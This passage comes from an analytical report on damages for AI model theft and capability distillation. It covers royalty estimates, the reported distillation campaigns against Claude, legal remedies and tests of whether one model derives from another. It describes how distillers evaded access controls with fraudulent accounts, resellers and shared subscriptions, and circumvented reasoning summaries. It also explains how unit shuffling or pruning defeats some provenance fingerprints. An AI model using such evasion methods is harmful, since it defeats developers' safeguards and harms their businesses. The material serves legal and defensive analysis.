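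The risk of a shutdown would put off many customers. A bank that builds its customer service on a stolen model could lose the service overnight and might have to explain to its regulator why it sent confidential data to a thief. Individuals and small companies are likely to care less, especially in countries where the developer does not sell access. The thief could also rename the model to hide where it came from, and the developer might then lose sales for months without knowing why.

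The developer also sells improvements to its model, fixes for faults and tools built around it, while the taker's copy stays as it was on 1 March unless the taker can improve it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may be able to train directly on feedback from their users, which a taker with few users could not do to the same extent.

A developer's own next release also makes a stolen model less attractive. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Claude Fable 5. Anyone who stole Fable 5 on its first day would have been selling the older model within three months.

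The customers most likely to switch are those who pay for the best closed model because nothing cheaper can do their work. Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model even though open models have improved. Mozilla estimates that open and closed models can both handle tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. Customers who use the developer's model for such tasks could already have switched to a cheaper open model, so they probably have other reasons to stay.

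The next table gives three invented outcomes over four months, all calculated with the same formula.

| What the taker does | Sales diverted | Price cut | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells quietly to a few customers | 1% | none | $0.02 billion |
| Sells openly, as in the worked case | 10% | 5% | $0.38 billion |
| Posts the weights, and many companies host them | 30% | 20% | $1.16 billion |

Ten per cent looks high for a single seller that has to find tens of thousands of chips and avoid an injunction. It could be too low if the thief posts the weights online, because established hosting companies already have the chips and the customers. But many of them would refuse to host a stolen model, at least where the developer can sue.

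Courts do not expect a precise figure. The Sedona Conference explains that the owner must prove that it suffered a loss, but can then estimate the amount on any reasonable basis. Nathan and colleagues point out that if the taker has only just begun selling, experts can forecast the lost profits and the length of the head start.

When a theft destroys a whole business, the loss is instead measured by the value of that business. In *Wellogix v. Accenture* (2013), investors had paid $8.5 million for 31 per cent of a software company, which valued the whole company at about $27 million. The company's expert testified that the theft had reduced this value to zero, and an appeals court upheld an award of $26.2 million. A start-up with a single model could make a similar claim, but a large developer with other products and a new model on the way could not.

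### The reasonable royalty

A developer that cannot prove lost sales may be able to claim a reasonable royalty instead. The court sets the royalty by imagining a negotiation between the two sides just before the theft, based on what each expected at the time.

The leading case is *University Computing v. Lykes-Youngstown* (1974). The defendants had taken a computerised inventory system, but the owner found out before they sold it to anyone, so there were no lost sales or profits. A federal appeals court upheld an award of $220,000, the price at which the owner had once offered the system to another company. The court also listed factors for juries to consider, including how a licence would have changed competition between the two sides, how the taker planned to use the secret and whether the taker had alternatives.

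In the worked case, the diverted sales come to $0.4 billion over four months, so a 25 per cent royalty would be $0.1 billion. The rate is an assumption, but it has some basis, because with a contribution margin of 50 per cent it splits the contribution from those sales equally between the two companies.

The form of the royalty matters if the taker has to stop early. If an injunction stops the taker after one month, the taker owes $25 million under a royalty on sales, but $100 million if the two sides would have agreed on a single payment for the whole four months.

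But a sensible developer would not accept less than $380 million for a licence that costs it $380 million in profit, so it would refuse a fee of $100 million. If the taker expects to make only $300 million from the model, as the previous section supposed, it would not pay the developer's minimum, and the two sides would never reach a deal. This is partly because the price cut costs the developer $180 million, most of which goes to customers rather than the taker.

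The law avoids this problem by assuming that both sides are willing to agree a licence. The Sedona Conference reports critics' objection that owners keep secrets so that competitors cannot have them. A court could favour the developer by giving most weight to the harm from competition, but the royalty would then be close to the lost profit and would need the same evidence.

Royalties made up just under 5 per cent of US trade-secret awards between 2000 and 2014, according to a count that the Sedona Conference cites. California law allows them only if the owner can prove neither its own loss nor the taker's gain.

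### Real licences as comparables

The best evidence for a royalty is what someone has paid for a similar licence. Many courts borrow a list of 15 factors from a patent case, *Georgia-Pacific v. U.S. Plywood* (1970), several of which depend on existing licences. The Sedona Conference warns that such licences are very unlikely to exist for a trade secret, because its value depends on secrecy.

A few AI deals are roughly comparable. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a custom version of its Gemini model to run Siri. At that price, four months would cost about $0.33 billion. Google would surely have charged a direct competitor more, however, because Apple was not going to sell access to the model to Google's customers. On the other hand, Apple's fee presumably includes custom work and support, which a thief does not get.

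Other deals cover both technology and staff. In 2024 Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million to license the models of the start-up Inflection and hire most of its staff. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion the same year in a similar deal with Character.AI. An expert would have to work out how much of each payment was for the models. Neither start-up had a model as valuable as the one in the worked case.

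Downloadable models are also comparables, since anyone can license many of them for free. A buyer in the worked case would therefore pay only for the four months before July.

An expert who does find a comparable licence must justify any royalty rate derived from a lump-sum fee. In *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025), the patent owner's expert had derived a rate from three licences that each specified a lump sum, and the Federal Circuit ordered a new trial on damages by eight votes to two (MacDonald, Sahlsten and Ott, 2025, *En Banc Court Scraps $20M Judgment Based on Inadmissible Expert Testimony*). An expert who turned Apple's $1 billion a year into a percentage of sales would face the same objection, unless there was evidence that Apple and Google had calculated the fee that way.

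A developer that has licensed its model cheaply to a partner does not have to accept the same fee as damages if the model is stolen. Under *Versata v. Ford*, it can seek the thief's gains instead, as Faegre Drinker explains.

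## Valuing capability copied through a model's outputs

No sensible developer would license its model's weights to a direct competitor, but most sell their models' answers to almost anyone. When a company trains a competing model on those answers, the original developer's weights stay secret, and it may even make a profit on the requests. Its loss comes later, when its customers start switching to the competing model.

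The loss from capability copied through a model's outputs is harder to value than the loss from stolen weights, because the copier did much of the work on the new model, has often paid for access, and can send requests that look just like an honest customer's.

### How distillation copies a capability

In the original form of distillation, engineers trained a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to every possible answer. Customers of a commercial model normally see only its answers, so most distillers now train on that text.

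*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways a distiller can use the teacher model: to write new training examples, set out its reasoning step by step, clean errors from existing data, or grade the student model's attempts at hard problems. A student that learns from grades benefits from the teacher's judgement even if it is never trained on text the teacher wrote about the subject.

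Stolen weights do everything the original model does, while a student model trained on the original's outputs learns mainly what the distiller asked about. The student also has to start from a capable base model.

Distillation is also an ordinary and often lawful technique. OpenAI offers tools that let business customers distil its models into smaller ones. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts Elon Musk's testimony, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to each other. A damages expert therefore has to ask what the taker could have achieved by distilling a model lawfully, such as a downloadable one whose licence permits it, and count only the advantage over that alternative as harm.

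### The campaigns against Claude

The most detailed public allegations are in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers that run large networks of fraudulent accounts.

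In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, the count for Alibaba was more than five times as high. The table combines the February figures with those in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

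| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
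| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The February total averages about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Alibaba's traffic was more conspicuous at its peak, when about 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or more than 850 each. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in MiniMax's case, the match between the traffic and the company's product plans. This is evidence of who sent the requests, but it doesn't show how much the resulting models improved.

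Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek, besides training on Claude's outputs, passed their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. A court could value this more easily than distillation, because each relayed request was a sale of Claude's output. But Anthropic could not have sold to customers in China, so only customers elsewhere could count towards its lost profit.

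None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. *US weighs new restrictions on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that the Chinese Embassy called the accusations unfounded. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai focused more on American motives, arguing that Washington wants to keep access to frontier AI, and competition over it, in line with its own interests.

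OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic about recent Chinese models. Its co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether they had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

### What a partial copy is worth

Suppose the taker in the worked case never gets the weights. Instead, it starts buying answers through false accounts on 1 March and collects 16 million exchanges. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost the taker $4 million.

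The taker trains its own model on the answers and starts selling it on 1 May, two months before the free model arrives. It diverts 4 per cent of the developer's sales, which costs the developer $20 million of contribution a month, or $40 million over the two months. If the taker had used only lawful teacher models, its model would have been slightly weaker and diverted 3 per cent, costing the developer $30 million, so distilling the developer's model accounts for $10 million of the loss.

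The taker's $4 million in fees, at a 50 per cent margin, also gave the developer $2 million of contribution that it would not otherwise have had, so its net loss is $8 million. If the taker paid with stolen cards and the developer had to refund the money, the developer would instead lose the $2 million it spent on answering the requests, and its total loss would be $12 million.

A claim for avoided development cost would be much larger. If distillation spared the taker two months of research at $100 million a month, the taker saved $196 million after paying $4 million for access.

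| What the figure measures | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees for the answers | $4 million |
| Developer's lost profit | $8 million |
| Research the taker avoided, if it saved two months | $196 million |
| Cost of developing the whole model, as of 1 March | $1,670 million |

The last figure is what the developer could claim as avoided cost if its weights had been stolen. It makes little sense for distillation, because the taker still had to develop a model. The $196 million figure is easier to defend, but it depends entirely on the assumption that distillation saved two months.

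The amount a taker spends is some evidence of what it expected to gain. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were as long as Lambert estimated for the earlier campaigns, they would cost about $14 million to $38 million at the same assumed price. Alibaba is unlikely to have paid that for a technique it thought useless. However, a distiller can pay well below the list price. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, reports that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams.

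### The estimate of up to $6 billion a year

US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies up to $6 billion a year. The estimate goes back at least to April 2026, when Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information about distillation. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026), which is based on that story, gives it as "billions of dollars in lost profits every year". The officials made the estimate privately and do not appear to have published a method.

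Without a method for estimating the loss, we can only work out what would have to be true for a given figure to be right. At the 50 per cent margin in the worked case, $6 billion of lost profit requires $12 billion of diverted sales. The same loss would result if distilled models had forced American companies to cut their prices by 5 per cent on $120 billion of sales, or from some combination of diverted sales and price cuts.

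The estimate also requires an assumption about how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation. Suppose competition from those models costs American companies $12 billion of profit a year. The loss from distillation is $6 billion a year if it accounts for half of the models' appeal to customers, and $1.2 billion if it accounts for a tenth. The calculation should mostly exclude customers in China, at least for a developer that does not sell there.

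Older estimates of intellectual-property theft have the same weakness. In 2017 the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private body, put the annual cost to the US economy at between $225 billion and $600 billion. Most of this was trade-secret theft, which the commission estimated at 1 to 3 per cent of national income. The percentages came from a 2014 study that reasoned from the size of other illicit activities, such as tax evasion and corruption, instead of adding up actual thefts.

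A top-down figure like this may be enough to persuade a government that a problem deserves attention, but it is no use to a developer in court, because the developer has to show its own loss from a particular taker's conduct. Dividing the $6 billion among the companies by market share would not help, because distillers chose their targets by capability.

### How much a student improves

Experiments show that distillation can work very well. In its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek compared two copies of the same downloadable model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. It trained the first by reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting problems and getting rewards for correct answers, and the second on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, the first copy scored 47.0 per cent and the second,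 distilled copy scored 72.6 per cent. On a programming test, the scores were 40.2 and 57.2 per cent.

DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it could use as many examples as it liked. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer. They trained a version of the same Qwen model on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the Qwen model's AIME score from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. Training on all 59,000 of their examples raised it only to 53.3 per cent, which is one more correct answer on the 30-question test.

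The number of exchanges is therefore a poor measure of how much the taker gained. The result also makes it harder to say who deserves the credit, because a thousand examples can hardly teach a model mathematics. They probably taught the student to make better use of what it had already learned in Alibaba's training.

Other work found clear limits to what a model can learn from another model's outputs. Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters liked the results, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and gained little in factual accuracy or in skills that the training examples did not cover. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that very small models often learned more from short, simple reasoning than from a strong model's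 long reasoning.

All these students were much weaker than the models that Chinese companies sell in late 2026. A developer near the frontier has its own reinforcement learning and synthetic data, so the same number of examples may add far less. A direct test would require training a near-frontier model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

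A lawsuit could overcome part of this problem, because a court can order the taker to hand over its base model and training data. If the taker used the answers only in the last stage of training, an expert could start from the saved base model and repeat only that stage. This would cost much less than two full runs, but perhaps still more than the $8 million at stake in the worked case.

### Large effect or small?

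The US agencies make the strongest claims, describing distillation as the "core" of the six accused companies' development strategy and saying it has greatly shortened their timelines and cut their costs. But they infer its importance mainly from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are evidence of effort more than of results.

Some details in the advisory also look wrong. It says that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but a defendant's lawyer would raise the discrepancy.

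The advisory also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. This criticism is fair but incomplete. DeepSeek said in its own paper that the figure covered only the final training run, and the omitted research and experiments could easily have cost much more than the omitted data.

Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It gives no data. The published experiments make the finding plausible, but Anthropic has a stake in it as both a competitor and a supporter of restrictions on chip exports to China.

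CNAS argues that it would be very surprising if skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market spent so much effort on something that did not benefit them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This behaviour is good evidence that distillers expect a benefit, but it shows only that they expect the benefit to be at least as large as the campaign's cost, which was small compared with the cost of developing a model.

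CNAS's comparison of data volumes is weaker. A third of Lambert's range for the tokens reported in February is about 8 to 21 times the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, whereas CNAS says it would be orders of magnitude more. DeepSeek also accounted for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges, which would give it roughly 1.4 billion to 3.6 billion tokens, less than it used for R1.

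Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, is sceptical that distillation matters most, because the heaviest user should then have had the best model. He noted in July that DeepSeek had made some of China's most powerful models, although it had far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic's September figures weaken this argument, since DeepSeek had 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, about 80 times its earlier total. Those exchanges cannot explain the models DeepSeek had already released, but these earlier models may have drawn on other American companies' models.

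IAPS adds a technical reason for doubt, which is that a teacher model's answers can interact unpredictably with what the student model has already learned and do not always improve it. CNAS itself concedes that the pattern of Chinese models' strengths does not show how much distillation contributed. These models come closest to American ones in programming and science, which are easy to distil but are also the skills that a company short of computing power would develop first.

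The evidence suggests that distillation improved the skills distillers targeted, and that the benefit was probably large for weaker developers. Nobody has shown that a leading Chinese developer would be years behind without distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted in October that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had quantified distillation's role in China's AI sector.

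### Why trade-secret and copyright claims fit poorly

A developer suing a distiller for trade-secret theft must identify the secret that was taken. But the weights stay on the developer's servers, and anyone with an account can get the model's ordinary answers. Beck Reed Riden thought *Compulife*, in which a bot collected millions of insurance quotes, offered developers some hope. Sokhansanj is more doubtful, because that case involved a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. A model has no stored list of answers that a distiller could gradually reconstruct.

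He accepted that the case would be different if distillers obtained hidden information such as a model's full reasoning, but wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and two months later it alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had got around this protection to obtain the full text. If Anthropic can prove this, it would have a much stronger trade secret claim than one based on ordinary answers. But the damages would cover only what the hidden reasoning added, and the distiller would argue that it could have learned nearly as much from the answers.

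Copyright is even less promising, because distillation does not copy the developer's software and a model's answers have no human author. Sokhansanj also warns that giving developers rights in those answers would let them control how other people use text that no one at the company wrote.

### What a contract claim could recover

Most developers' terms of service forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models. To sue for breach, a developer doesn't have to prove secrecy or authorship, but it has to show that the taker agreed to the terms. This may be difficult if a reseller opened the accounts, and impossible if the taker bought old conversations from a data vendor, as SenseTime allegedly did. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct attacks. The original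 customer paid full price for a genuine request, and the developer has no contract with the company that later trains on the answer.

Contract damages put the developer in the position it would have been in if the taker had kept its promise. In the distillation version of the worked case, this is the $8 million of lost profit, which the developer would have to prove with reasonable certainty. US courts rarely make a party that breaks a contract hand over its gains, and they do not normally award punitive damages. In most cases, the developer therefore could not recover the $196 million in research costs that the taker avoided.

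A developer could try to avoid the problem by setting damages for breach in its terms. The social network X did this in 2024, at $15,000 for every million posts someone collects beyond a daily limit. At that rate, damages for 16 million exchanges would be only $240,000. A developer could choose a higher rate, but a court would enforce it only if it were a reasonable forecast of the loss rather than a penalty.

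Federal copyright law may also block the claim. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a website that publishes song lyrics accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The Second Circuit held that the website, which did not own the copyright in the lyrics, could not use a contract to get essentially the same right. A distiller could make the same argument about a model's answers. Henderson and Lemley think these cases could undermine AI companies' terms, especially bans on competition. Other courts have been more willing to enforce such contracts, so the result may depend on where the developer sues.

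### What a computer-access claim could recover

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Breaking a website's terms generally does not violate the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Act concerns which parts of a system a person may enter, whatever their purpose. A customer who uses a valid account to collect a model's answers and trains another model on them has probably not violated the Act.

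False accounts strengthen the claim, especially when the taker returns under another name after the developer has banned it. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit upheld convictions of people who entered other people's details to get past the checks on a public website. Distillers who used stolen passwords or access keys would be in a similar position. According to CNAS, some of this conduct could also be wire fraud.

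A developer that proved a violation would still not recover much money. The Act lets a victim sue if it has lost at least $5,000 in a year, but it defines loss mainly as the costs of responding to the intrusion, of repairing the system and of any interruption of service. The definition does not list profit lost to a competing model. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the defendant kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. In 2017 the court awarded Facebook $79,640.50. Facebook also got a permanent injunction. Such an injunction would be worth more to an AI developer than the damages if the taker had assets in the United States.

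Defence can cost far more than investigating any one campaign. Anthropic has built systems to detect distillation, and Claude now summarises its reasoning, which also gives honest customers less information. The US agencies recommend that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why. A developer would struggle to charge these costs to a single taker, because it would need the same defences against the others.

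### The government response

Developers have turned to the government because they have so little prospect of success with private claims. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, on 22 April 2026. The bill would direct the government to identify and punish foreign companies that extract capabilities from American models. In July, Sokhansanj still described it as a proposal that had passed committee.

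The White House issued memorandum NSTM-4 a day after the committee vote. In it, the White House accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The government's commitments in the memorandum include helping companies detect distillation and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to TechRepublic's *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’*. The memorandum gives developers no new right to sue.

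The debate became more urgent in July, when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release compressed a year of unresolved argument into a single news cycle. Also in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, continued to distinguish covert industrial distillation from legitimate distillation, which he called vital to open innovation.

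The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act already authorises sanctions for serious theft of trade secrets, and the government first used it in February 2026. But The Next Web notes that it is an open question whether a model's answers count as trade secrets. This uncertainty hampers lawsuits and could hamper the sanctions too.

Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes a sequence of penalties that avoids the question. The government would first put the companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. It would then use emergency powers to cut them off from American cloud computing, and freeze their assets only if they continued. CNAS would start with the resellers. It notes that the Entity List may not stop an American company from answering a listed company's requests, because the Commerce Department does not currently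 treat such services as exports.

Sanctions would not compensate developers. They could reduce future losses by keeping American businesses from using a distilled model, but many of the accused companies publish their weights, and anyone who has already downloaded a model can keep running it. Martindale also reports that China warned in September that it would take countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI industry.

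## Proving use and separating the stolen part's contribution

Most of the calculations so far assume that the taker used what it took. A developer has to prove that use and then show how much of the taker's profit came from it. A taker can be liable for acquiring a secret it never uses, but the developer would usually recover little. In a civil case, the developer only has to show that use is more likely than not, a lower standard than in a criminal trial, but even this can be hard with an AI model.

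If a salesman takes a customer list to a new employer and the employer starts calling those customers, the victim can see that the list is being used. The use of a stolen training method is harder to see, because the visible result is a better model, which the rival was trying to release anyway.

Copied weights are easier to trace than a stolen method. The thief is running the developer's own weights, or weights derived from them, so an expert with both files can compare them. A stolen method slightly affects nearly all of a model's weights, but it can't be identified from any one of them. Two developers that use the same method from different random starting points end up with different weights, so comparing the files does not reveal the shared method.

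Developers' limited understanding of their own models matters more for calculating damages than for proving use, because it makes it harder to say how much a particular method improved the model. To prove use, the developer has to show what the rival's engineers did during training, and their code and logs may record that even if nobody understands the finished model. The law firm Beck Reed Riden attributes much of the difficulty to this lack of understanding, and quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman admitting it in 2024, but it seems to explain less than the firm suggests.

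### Logs, training records and code

Access logs can prove that someone copied the files, but not that anyone used them, because the developer cannot log what happens on someone else's computers.

Evidence of use mostly comes from discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents. Copied code can be easy to recognise. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), a California federal court let a claim proceed because the rival's software allegedly had the same oddities and bugs as Autodesk's. In AI training code, the equivalent might be a workaround for a fault that only the victim's computers had.

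To judge whether a rival used a stolen method, an expert would look at the rival's history of experiments. A team that developed a method itself normally has records of failed attempts. If the team's first experiment used the victim's exact settings, that suggests copying, although the settings might also have come from a published paper. If the rival applied for a patent on closely related technology soon after the theft, that can also support an inference of use.

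These records may not survive until discovery. Beck Reed Riden advises developers to demand, no later than the day they sue, that a suspected taker preserve its engineering records.

### Testing whether one model derives from another

Researchers have developed several tests of whether one model derives from another, partly to help developers of downloadable models enforce their licences. These tests could also identify stolen weights.

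*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was copied from another. It relies on the fact that an engineer can shuffle the units inside a layer, along with their connections, without changing the model's answers. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. In a copy, each unit should pair with the one in the same position, even after further training. If the developers trained the models separately, the pairing comes out in a random order. A layer of a real model has thousands of units, and even with ten, the chance of all of them lining up by luck is 1 in 3,628,800.

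Zhu and colleagues applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs among 21 downloadable models and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used to train the original. The tests also confirmed that the model that leaked from Mistral in January 2024 derives from Meta's Llama 2.

The expert can set the test's false-alarm rate in advance. At a threshold of one in a million, the test would wrongly link about one in a million pairs of separately trained models. That rate holds as long as the developer trained its own model in a standard way, whatever the rival did.

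A thief could defeat this test by shuffling the units, which takes almost no effort, so Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that first matches units by how they respond to the same inputs. The second test reliably distinguished related from unrelated models, even after the researchers had retrained whole layers from scratch, but it does not give an exact error rate. Neither test is meant to detect distillation, because a student model can start from its own random weights.

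Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it cheaper to run, defeats some other tests. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared Llama 2 with pruned versions of itself. One measure of similarity between weights fell almost to zero, and another stayed below 0.58. By contrast, *AttnDiff* (2026), a test based on models' patterns of attention within a text, gave every pruned copy a similarity of at least 0.9879. An expert who relied on such a score would also have to show that unrelated models score much lower.

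A developer can also prepare for a theft by planting a fingerprint in its model. For example, it can train the model to memorise certain texts, then check whether a suspect model has memorised them too. In *EverTracer* (2025), three of four ways of pruning reduced the success rate of such a fingerprint below 30 per cent. A second measure, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, stayed above 0.74. The paper calls this a strong and reliable signal, but a judge might reasonably want more evidence before finding that a company had stolen a model.

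*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) used a similarity test to compare Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with one of Alibaba's Qwen models. It found a correlation of 0.927 between statistical patterns in the two models and concluded that Huawei had probably built its model from Alibaba's, which Huawei denied. The paper also argues that the test is robust because the pattern survived the 15 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reported, but this assumes that Huawei started from Alibaba's model, which is the point in dispute.

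### Testing a model from outside

A thief that sells answers over the internet is unlikely to publish the model's weights, so before legal discovery the developer can only test the suspect model by sending it questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation. It gives the suspect and the original the same random fragments of text and counts how often they continue with the same token. It then checks whether the suspect agrees with the original significantly more often than with any of several unrelated models. If the suspect agreed with the original on 600 of 1,000 fragments and with the closest unrelated model on 400, the test would point to copying.

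Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models. When it identified one model as derived from another, it was right 90 to 95 per cent of the time, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derived models. It can miss a copy that has had heavy further training, and it can wrongly link unrelated models trained on similar data. The largest models had 4 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and the researchers did not try the test against a thief who was trying to avoid detection.

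The test would also be less reliable for a developer that screened every rival on the market. Suppose it detects 85 per cent of copies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of unrelated models. In a group of 100 copies and 100 unrelated models, it would flag 85 copies and 5 others, so 94 per cent of the flagged models would be copies. But if only one of 100 rival services is a copy, the test has an 85 per cent chance of flagging it and will wrongly flag about five others, so on average only about one flagged service in seven would be a copy.

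Such a result might still persuade a judge to let the case reach discovery, especially if the developer had another reason to suspect that company. An expert could then compare the weights directly.

### The timing of a rival's progress

Unusually fast progress can also be evidence of use. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive and a former head of hardware of taking its source code to a new company, AllRide. AllRide demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of them left. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide also put its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The expert said WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

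In the worked case, timing would be strong evidence of use if the taker had never trained a large model and then, in March, started selling one as good as the developer's. Timing is much weaker evidence against an established AI company whose models improve after it hires an engineer, because such companies improve their models all the time.

One way to allow for industry-wide progress is to compare the rival with developers that had no access to the secret. Suppose the rival and these other developers all normally gain 3 points a quarter on some index. In the quarter after the hire, the rival gains 9 and the others gain 7. Industry-wide progress then accounts for 4 of the rival's 6 extra points. The stolen method could explain at most the other 2, which might also come from the rival's own research or from luck.

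### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI had logs but little evidence of what happened afterwards. Its case concerned eight engineers and executives who left in quick succession in the summer of 2025, nearly all of them for OpenAI. It alleged that Xuechen Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account. A second engineer had allegedly copied source code to his own device, along with a recording of a meeting at which Musk discussed the company's plans and contracts.

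The allegations about the others were weaker. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reported that two had admitted keeping work chats on their own devices and later sharing them with an unidentified third party. Another had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. Two more had gone to OpenAI, but xAI did not allege that they had taken anything.

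xAI's best evidence against OpenAI itself was that two of the employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter at around the time they took the files. Judge Lin found this too little to suggest that OpenAI had encouraged them, and xAI had not alleged that any of them used its secrets after joining OpenAI. She thought that holding OpenAI liable anyway could expose any company that hired someone who had taken files from a previous job.

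OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), argued that xAI was relying on "inevitable disclosure", the theory that someone who knows a company's secrets cannot help using them in a similar job elsewhere. California does not recognise this theory, so a developer there needs evidence of what the former employee or the new employer did.

After the February dismissal, xAI asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused because xAI should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). On 15 June she found that xAI's amended complaint still did not show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. Claims Journal reported that she dismissed the case without leave to amend, calling further attempts "futile".

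xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), which reported the notice of appeal in July. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet.

The rulings make use hard to prove, because the rival may hold the only evidence of it and does not have to hand it over until a judge accepts that use is plausible. A developer could sue the former employee first. Lin thought xAI might have valid claims against a couple of its former staff, and discovery in a case against one of them could show whether any files reached the new employer. A test like that of Nikolić and colleagues might provide evidence that a rival used stolen weights, but no comparable test exists for a training method.

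### Apportionment: Trinseo v. KBR

A developer that proves use cannot automatically claim all of the taker's profit. Apportionment means separating the part of a gain or loss that the stolen item caused from the rest. In January 2026, a plaintiff that had not done this lost its entire award.

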